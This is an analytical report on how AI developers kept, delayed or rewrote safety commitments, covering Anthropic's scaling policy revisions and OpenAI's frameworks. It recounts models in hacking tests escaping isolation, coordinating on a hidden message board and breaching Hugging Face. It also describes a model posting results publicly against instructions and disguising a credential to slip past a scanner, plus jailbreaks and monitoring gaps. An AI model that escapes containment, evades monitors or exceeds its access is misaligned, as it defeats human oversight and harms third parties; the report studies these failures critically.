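In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Citing people familiar with the team's work, *Fortune* reported that month that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

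Leike's statement is good evidence of a shortage, because he led the work and made the statement under his own name. The claim that OpenAI never supplied the 20 percent, however, comes from unnamed people. The promise was also easy to misread, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, an amount that became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. OpenAI did not say how much it would supply each year.

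Taken literally, OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research runs until July 2027, so it is not yet overdue. But less than a year after announcing it, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the computing power. The company could show whether it is keeping the promise by publishing how much computing power it has used for this research since 2023, whichever team did the work.

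### Promises kept, and how the cases compare

The same companies also met some commitments on time. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had safeguards against misuse in place, including a monitor that could block dangerous requests and identity checks for heavy users of risky features. Outside testers had spent 3,526 hours attacking an important part of this system. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, which consistently get around the protections, and British government testers developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that its other layers of protection made the remaining risk acceptable.

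Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised in *Path to Astra* to give details of its safety testing in the system card at launch. The card came out with the model on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* directs readers to it. OpenAI kept that promise, but the same card lacks the risk tiers, so the company apparently only partly kept another reporting promise.

OpenAI may also have kept a more demanding promise. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires it to halt development of a model with Critical ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Park reports in *OpenAI Pauses Astra at 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* that after Astra reached that level, the company slowed research and strengthened security before any release. But the framework requires a halt, not a slowdown, and a trade-press report is thin evidence. An assessor would need to know when OpenAI specified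 the safeguards and what work continued until then.

xAI, for its part, finished its December 2025 framework two days before SB 53 took effect.

| Promise | Result | Delay | What the company accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's safety framework | Late | Just over 6 months | The dates, which are its own |
| xAI's honesty limit | Not applied to Grok Code Fast 1 | Never met for that model | The score, but no breach |
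| Model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late, if an experimental release counts | 22 days | The date, but no breach |
| Tests of the Deep Think update | Disputed; no results published at launch | 7 days until the next model's card | That it relied partly on earlier tests |
| Misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed wording | Not in place at release | Unclear wording and limited monitoring |
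| OpenAI's risk tiers | Partial | Missing from June to at least September 14, 2026 | No breach |
| OpenAI's 20 percent of computing power | Reportedly not delivered | Not due until July 2027 | No public figure in the evidence here |
| Misuse safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | On time | None | Remaining weaknesses |
| System card for GPT-6 Astra | On time | None | Not disputed |
| xAI's framework under California law | On time | None | Not disputed |

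xAI's late framework is the only clear failure that the company has effectively conceded. The breach of the honesty limit is almost as clear because the company's own numbers show it, although the company did not admit it. In the other disputed cases, the companies accept many of the facts but deny that they broke a promise. The allegations about Deep Think's underlying model and the undelivered computing power rely most on critics or unnamed insiders.

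The table can't show how often these companies miss their commitments, because watchdogs look for failures and promises kept on time seldom make the news. The sample also makes companies that disclose little look better. Nobody outside xAI would have known that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit if the company had not published the score, and OpenAI's critics found the gap in its internal monitoring by reading its system card. An assessor comparing companies should therefore count the promises that outsiders can't check, as well as those known to be broken.

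## AI commitments that were changed as they came due

A company can avoid missing a safety commitment by changing it before it comes due. The best-documented case is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic publishes each version with a date and usually some reasons. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy from if-then commitments, according to its announcement of the third version (Anthropic, 2026). If a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels largely blank, intending to fill them in as models improved.

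In the 2023 text, Anthropic also promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

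### Three days late, then three months longer

Version 1 required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late. Version 2, released the same day, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the three extra days had improved the tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work.

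The review found three other shortfalls. Testers had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests omitted basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. In one subject, Anthropic had not designed the tests with the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The company judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

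The three-day delay was trivial, and outsiders might never have learned of it if Anthropic had not reported it. Lengthening the testing interval from three months to six is harder to justify. Anthropic announced the change after missing the three-month deadline, and the benefit of three extra days is a reason to allow a few more days, not another three months. By the moved-standard test, which compares the latest rule with the original, the permitted gap between tests had doubled without evidence that models had become less dangerous or were improving more slowly. Careful tests twice a year may still catch more than rushed tests four times a year, but Anthropic's summary includes no comparison that would show this.

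### The third safety level

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the third level's safeguards because it could no longer make a strong case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people make biological weapons. The safeguards included filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic had not shown that the risk was high, and more than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still could not settle the question. A cautious reading of an if-then commitment requires applying safeguards when the evidence becomes uncertain, as Anthropic did.

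Earlier that month, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the same standard. The standard had already exempted the company from guarding against theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. On May 14, in what Anthropic called a minor revision, version 2.2 extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

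Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, has described confusion inside the company about what the security standard meant. Some colleagues thought it required stopping even skilled engineers with authorized access from stealing model weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others were aiming for a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic probably met.

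The narrowing looks more like delay than revision. Anthropic made it just before the standard took effect, and Karnofsky's explanation was that the measure was difficult, which is normally a reason to take longer. Nothing in Anthropic's public summary suggests that insiders had become less dangerous. The company had some protection against them, since its 2024 security plans included requiring more than one person to authorize access to the weights. But it could say it had met the standard on time partly because the standard no longer covered the thieves who are hardest to stop.

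### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes the changes. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. It remained committed to the third-level safeguards regardless of what other companies did. It had planned to require itself to protect against theft by foreign states, but moved that protection to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

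Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but models entered a "zone of ambiguity" where tests could prove neither safety nor danger. Studies that might have settled the matter took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had concluded that stopping the most skilled state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

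Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he wanted to remove the pressure that the old policy put on Anthropic's judgments about its models. Under that policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. This would have done the company great harm and, in his view, brought the public little benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he did not think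 Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgments.

He also thought the commitments had worked only when they were ambitious but achievable. Protection against jailbreaks required many departments to cooperate, and the policy gave them a shared reason to do the work. The higher levels didn't have this effect. Staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope the requirements didn't come due soon.

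Karnofsky's testimony about the pressure is more credible because it embarrasses his employer, but it doesn't show that dropping the pause was the best remedy. Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Without the pause, it is easier to say honestly that a model has crossed a threshold, but saying so also does less to protect people.

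By the four questions for telling delay from revision, version 3.0 openly revised Anthropic's obligations but not its view of the danger. Anthropic announced it before declaring that any model had reached the higher thresholds. The evidence it gave was mostly about how hard it was to measure the thresholds and build the safeguards. It still considered theft by foreign states dangerous enough to recommend strong protection to everyone. In place of the pause, it promised regular Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. These may help outsiders notice a danger, but they don't stop a thief or a badly behaved model the way a pause could.

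A smaller requirement was closer to coming due. Under the old policy, once a model crossed the threshold of being able to do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the promise of an affirmative case.

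Anthropic had partly prepared a substitute when it released the previous model, by promising a report on the risk of sabotage for every significantly stronger model. It published such a report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its finding. Outsiders cannot tell from this record whether the company avoided an obligation that had already come due, because the junior-researcher threshold depended on judgments that Anthropic called more subjective than it would like.

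### The people who relied on the promise

Critics objected less to the new policy than to what Anthropic's staff had told them about the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. Some of them said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. In an earlier public exchange, reproduced by thezvi, someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy.

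Hubinger later said he had meant that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that the lines would never move. This distinction is partly fair, since the policy always allowed revision. But a promise to pause gives outsiders little assurance if the company can withdraw it when a pause approaches, and Hubinger did not hint at that possibility in his original answer. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He has also said that he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who made important plans based on those promises.

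Thezvi concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, but gave it credit for admitting the change in advance. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for having made the promise. The Future of Life Institute instead urged Anthropic, in its 2026 index, to reverse course on version 3.0.

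Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable warning to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic called the risk too high but defended the release would attract less attention. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without copying the new reports.

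In Anthropic's defense, they point out that it did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Its Risk Reports also cover some models that only its own staff use, and explain why the company decided to proceed. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise it would not keep. But they think it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releasing the most capable models. Neither measure depends on what rivals do, so competition does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

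### When safeguards depend on rivals

Anthropic's pause commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Version 2 made the exception much broader. If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

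Version 3.0 made Anthropic's weaker set of safeguards the default, which applies unless other companies adopt stronger safeguards or Anthropic has a clear lead. Previously, the strict set applied unless Anthropic invoked the exception. Anthropic therefore no longer has to justify doing less, and outsiders can no longer watch for the moment when it invokes the exception.

The old exception also relied on the argument that if a rival had already created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it. As thezvi points out, the new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, when the added risk may not be small. A leading company can still argue with some force that it would fall behind, because its lead may last only months, but its case is weaker than that of a company responding to a danger someone else has created.

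The other large developers' 2025 frameworks took rivals into account in different ways. OpenAI allowed itself to reduce safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without them. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model that added little to what was already available might never reach that level.

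OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because OpenAI must make a public statement to use it. Google DeepMind's clause is so open-ended that it could cover almost any missing safeguard. Under Meta's clause, a competitor's release could lower a model's assessed risk without Meta changing a rule.

### A threshold that arrived within nine months

Anthropic revised version 3 four times by July 2026, and not all of the revisions weakened the rules. In April, version 3.2 tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought fit, as it always could.

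In May, Anthropic changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons in version 3.3 of its policy. The earlier threshold, as described in the February Roadmap, was a model that could "significantly help" a team cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. The current policy sets a higher bar for the model's ability, which must be enough to substitute for scarce world-class experts, but the damage need only be comparable to Covid-19's. A model could therefore meet either threshold without meeting the other. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat. Without test results for both versions, nobody can say whether the change postponed any safeguard.

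The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research matters more. Version 3.0 set it at the point where two years of earlier progress would take only one, which had been the old policy's measure for its highest research threshold. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the progress of AI abilities, not the productivity of researchers. The difference is large, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year:

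normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement

year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement

By version 3.4, a model could also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company could also declare the threshold met if it expected progress to double and automation was a plausible cause. Including expected progress makes the rule more cautious, because the company doesn't have to wait for the doubling to happen.

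On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though Anthropic was uncertain. The next day, it declared in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

So Anthropic dropped the pause commitment about eight and a half months before it reached the point at which, by Karnofsky's account, the old policy would have forced it to pause or slow down. Under that policy, it might have invoked the exception for rivals instead. Anthropic's leaders had not known the date, but in February they already thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years. Version 3.0 was not a missed deadline, but the early announcement counts for less in Anthropic's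 favor than it would have if the commitment had been many years from coming due.

The declaration is also relevant to Karnofsky's argument about pressure. Once crossing the threshold no longer required a pause, Anthropic declared it crossed without waiting for proof. Removing that requirement may have made the company more candid, as Karnofsky hoped, or its models may have improved. If he is right, Anthropic's earlier findings that its models had not crossed the threshold deserve more suspicion.

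Outside reviewers could not fully determine when the threshold was reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic may have recognized the threshold late, but the public evidence is not enough to establish that.

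### A delay without a commitment

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed a model although no rule required it to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. It had paused the general release of new advanced models too, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

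The old pause commitment was supposed to produce actions like these, and they suggest that Anthropic may accept a delay that hurts its competitive position even without that commitment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide when its security is good enough, so outsiders have no standard for judging whether the training is premature. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should slow down, but still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable."

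### The dated goals

The Roadmap is easier to audit than the thresholds because its goals have calendar dates. Anthropic (2026) lists each change with a reason, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording. The company calls the Roadmap's targets public goals rather than hard commitments, and it judges its own results.

| Goal | First target date | Result by Anthropic's account |
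|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
| First phase of a test environment with extreme security | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then broadly achieved |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Complete by July 8 |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Built |
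| Checks that Claude models follow Anthropic's written principles | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved; retired October 19 |
| Automated attacks that find more weaknesses than outside testers | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |

The automated attacks are the strongest result, because Anthropic had set a test it could fail. It compared its automated system with outside testers on eight questions about biological weapons, each against three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the testers had weeks or months. Anthropic met this goal 87 days early.

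Anthropic delayed the security test environment but explained the delay well. Ten days before the deadline, it pushed the date back four and a half months to free people for broader security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It had also begun to doubt that isolated networks were practical within the next year or two. It broadly met the new date, although it had done little work on the physical security controls in the plan.

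Anthropic had a good reason to change one part of its goal on written principles, but it fell short on another. It had promised to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the principles, and stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had also promised to test its safety arguments thoroughly, but admitted testing them less extensively than it had intended. This counts as a shortfall because Anthropic did not retire the whole goal until 18 days after the deadline. By October 19, it had not set a new date for the testing.

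Five goals remained open on that date. Two of them, centralized monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development and automatic investigation of attacks, are due on January 1, 2027. Anthropic had expected to finish most of its original goals by the time AI could dramatically speed up research. When it declared in November that it had met that threshold, the monitoring goal was not yet due and still unfinished, although the current policy lists it among the safeguards for models with that capability.

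## Warnings missed before AI models under test broke into other companies' systems

Anthropic's unfinished goal of monitoring its own AI development concerns a danger that OpenAI faced in July 2026, when AI models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks beforehand. Turner based his incubation model on disasters that took years to develop, so a case that unfolded within one summer is a demanding test of it.

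### What OpenAI's staff knew

Most of the dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026. In May, models that were meant to work alone began using an internal system as a message board to communicate with one another. Around May 26, an internal team saw a model using the board and also saw models reaching the internet without permission.

On June 27, a security tool alerted staff to unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that the models being tested were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

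Late on July 4, the models' activity knocked out the system that hosted the message board. Responders opened a security incident the next day, found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control, took the system offline and revoked the models' credentials. The repair wiped the board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By the end of July 8, the models had internet access again and had built a new board.

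The models broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. Another alert reached OpenAI's security staff on July 19, and they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They linked OpenAI's models to the attack on July 20, and the company disclosed this on July 21.

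| Date in 2026 | Who had the information | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team | Models were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | No response on record before June 27 |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Models in a hacking test were using the message board | Let the test continue |
| July 5–6 | Leaders and responders handling the outage | Someone had taken control of an internal system | Repaired it; tests restarted July 7 |
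| July 17 | Staff who contacted Hugging Face | Hugging Face had suffered an attack | Asked about OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | Security responders | Unusual activity, then credentials that matched the attack | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

One team knew about the message board in late May, and the on-call staff identified it a month later. Eight days after that, OpenAI says, the board's existence was still "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for handling the July outage. They therefore repaired the damaged system without knowing that the models had been using it to work together.

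The June 27 decision is easier to understand given that OpenAI had told the models to hack, so signs of hacking could look like the test working as intended. The internet access seen in May is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI had deliberately blocked it.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ in how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI wrote in the shorter one that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response," but in the full report only that they "could have." The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticized the weaker wording and argued that nobody should dismiss models messaging each other or reaching the internet.

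No outside reviewer has settled the question. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Their review therefore left out all three earlier warnings. OpenAI's admissions are credible because they embarrass the company, but outsiders cannot tell whether there were other warnings.

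### Protections that did not cover the tests

OpenAI's public products had protections that the tests lacked, including filters for dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviewed risky actions. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had left such safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. This is a good reason to remove the filters, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try.

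A monitor that only alerts staff need not affect a test's result, so protecting the result is a poor reason to do without one. OpenAI already had systems that read a model's written reasoning and flagged signs of misbehavior. Before the incident, these systems covered many of OpenAI's main training runs and most of its staff's use of AI for programming, but not the hacking tests.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained the gap by saying it had focused on the work it considered most dangerous, where advanced models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It had also tested the isolation around its hacking tests and trusted it. Cost may also have mattered, since OpenAI now estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, but the company has not given cost as the reason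 for the gap.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it built that system after the incident, with the benefit of hindsight. The alert would also have helped only if staff acted on it, and the on-call staff had let the test continue after the alert on June 27.

That alert came 14 days before the breach, and the May sighting came more than six weeks before. OpenAI therefore lost more time by failing to act on what its staff had seen than by failing to monitor the tests. Stopping one test in June might not have been enough, though. OpenAI interrupted its tests in July but restarted them without understanding what the models had been doing.

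### A warning that OpenAI acted on

Around the same time, OpenAI handled a similar warning much better. It had given some staff access to a different internal model that could work on a problem for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model got around the restrictions on its test environment and posted results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company. In another case, it disguised a password-like credential to get it past a security scanner.

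OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. It then replayed some of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI restored limited access only after that, several weeks before it published this account on July 20.

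OpenAI saw models escape their restrictions in both cases. It credits its success with the first model to limited, monitored use, which made the problem visible and gave staff a way to intervene. The hacking tests lacked that kind of monitoring, and the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI therefore knew how to respond to this kind of warning but had not applied the same approach everywhere.

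### Had OpenAI promised to monitor the tests?

The missing monitoring counts as a delayed measure only if OpenAI had agreed to it. In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had warned about models that could bypass isolation or monitoring. It listed monitoring by another AI system as a possible safeguard, but described the list as illustrative, not a checklist it would always follow.

The framework's firm requirements applied in two situations. A model with High hacking ability needed safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI used it in a "large-scale internal deployment," and a model with Critical ability needed safeguards even during development. It is unclear whether the July tests met either condition. The size of the deployment depends on whether one counts people or agents, which are separate running copies of the models. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the main model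 involved, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, but METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that had posted on the message board.

As for the second condition, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought the incident itself showed Critical ability. But OpenAI was running the tests partly to find out how capable its models were. If a company adds safeguards only after a test reveals a dangerous ability, the test takes place without them. To partly address this, OpenAI was supposed to add extra safeguards under the framework to models it expected to reach the Critical level. An assessor would need to know what OpenAI had expected of this model before July.

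On this evidence, the lack of monitoring was a missed warning rather than a delay in carrying out an agreed measure. An explicit earlier promise to monitor such tests would change that conclusion.

There is a stronger case for calling OpenAI's escalation procedure late. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, described a broad incident response plan that let employees report problems and set out how to judge their severity and notify the right teams. A month later, the on-call staff identified the message board, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. If a measure is complete only when it works in practice, the plan was incomplete.

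OpenAI could reply that the failure did not breach the plan, because the plan did not yet specify which kinds of model behavior staff had to escalate. But the published description did not indicate that these rules were missing. The company is now writing them, along with rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

### The pauses and the delay of Astra

After the incident, OpenAI suspended much of its research use of advanced models that could run code or reach the internet, and let each project resume only after checking it. On July 25 it stopped all work on the internal model that had done most of the hacking. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) on the latest models it planned to release. It paused its largest planned training run for longer, until August 28.

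Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." The second reason was Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government it would delay the release.

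On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. It said that after the two-week pause it had continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while holding back some larger training runs. The framework required OpenAI to halt until it had specified safeguards, and to have safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk while development continued. It is unclear whether OpenAI met these requirements, because that depends on when it specified the safeguards and whether they were already working when the smaller-scale work went ahead. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, but it had not announced an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the release was delayed.

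In April 2025, OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It did not clearly meet that expectation. On August 7, 2026, it said Astra might have reached that level, and on August 18 it still described an update to cover such models as future work. The statement was weaker than a promise, but OpenAI had more than a year to act on it.

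The most important change was to make monitoring compulsory. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For Astra, the requirement also covers ordinary use with tools. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the problem is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

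Under this rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on June 27 the test continued because they saw no need to stop it. CyberScoop reported that work would pause automatically if problems were unresolved, but OpenAI's rule still relies on people to pause it. The company was still building a way to end tests automatically when staff fail to respond.

These measures are now agreed, so an assessor can start measuring how long they take to implement, counting from August 18 at the latest. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, quotes an August statement in which OpenAI said it had extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including training and tests. The company wrote on August 26 that it was still expanding monitoring of its other models toward all work with tools, and gave no completion date.

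### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. But Anthropic's position was that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's because its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

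That position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own incidents, unless the company had since strengthened its guardrails or considered the incidents much less serious. Anthropic later delayed a training run, which suggests that it came to see more value in waiting, although it denied that a security incident was the reason.

The incidents alone do not show that Anthropic, like OpenAI, missed warnings. Whether it did depends on when its staff first saw signs of the behavior, whom they told, and whether they kept the tests running.

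### How well Turner's model fits

Turner's idea of scattered information fits the OpenAI case best. Different people saw the unauthorized internet access, the message board and the damage to the internal system, and the leaders handling the outage lacked some of this information. OpenAI's explanation also matches one problem on Hopkins's list, that an organization may have no category for what it has learned. The company wrote that such behavior does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories."

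The July outage also resembles one of Turner's decoys, a lesser problem that draws attention from a larger one. Responders knew how to deal with the broken system and the software flaw, and they repaired the system within about a day and reported the flaw to the software's supplier. But the models still had the same reasons to look for a way out, and they found another soon after the tests restarted.

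One of those reasons was that some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. The test's creators had raised this possibility, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that models discussed on the message board. The creators are only a weak example of the dismissed outsiders Turner described, because they were commenting on the test's quality, not warning of a danger.

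Other parts of the case fit poorly. The trouble built up over about two months, not years, although this may just reflect how quickly AI models work. More importantly, OpenAI's mistaken belief was only that the isolation around these particular tests was strong enough. It had no settled belief that models would stay where it put them. It had warned in 2025 that they might not, and had already paused another model for getting around its restrictions.

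Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The on-call staff may have received many alerts about hacking tests and correctly dismissed most of them. Without knowing how many they received, an assessor cannot judge how unusual the June 27 alert should have seemed.

Whether Turner's model explains the June 27 decision depends on what the responders were thinking. If they believed the models were only doing what the test required, they misread a sign of danger, as his model predicts. If they realized that the models were breaking out of their restrictions and still thought the test was worth continuing, they responded badly to a warning they had understood, which Turner did not count as incubation. OpenAI has published the responders' decision but not their reasons. The reasons may still become public, because Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August and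 other states have asked it to preserve its internal documents.

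## Which explanations fit AI developers

AI developers rarely publish the discussions behind a late or missing safeguard, so an assessor has to infer the cause from what the companies did, the reasons they gave, and what a few departing employees have said about working there.

No single explanation fits every case. Competition best explains why companies relax promises that could make them lose their lead, and poor measurement often lets them do so without clearly breaking a rule. Overload probably explains some of the lapses at OpenAI. Each of the other explanations fits a few cases.

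### What Coxon and Robinson said

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He said AI companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of concentrating on beating each other (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

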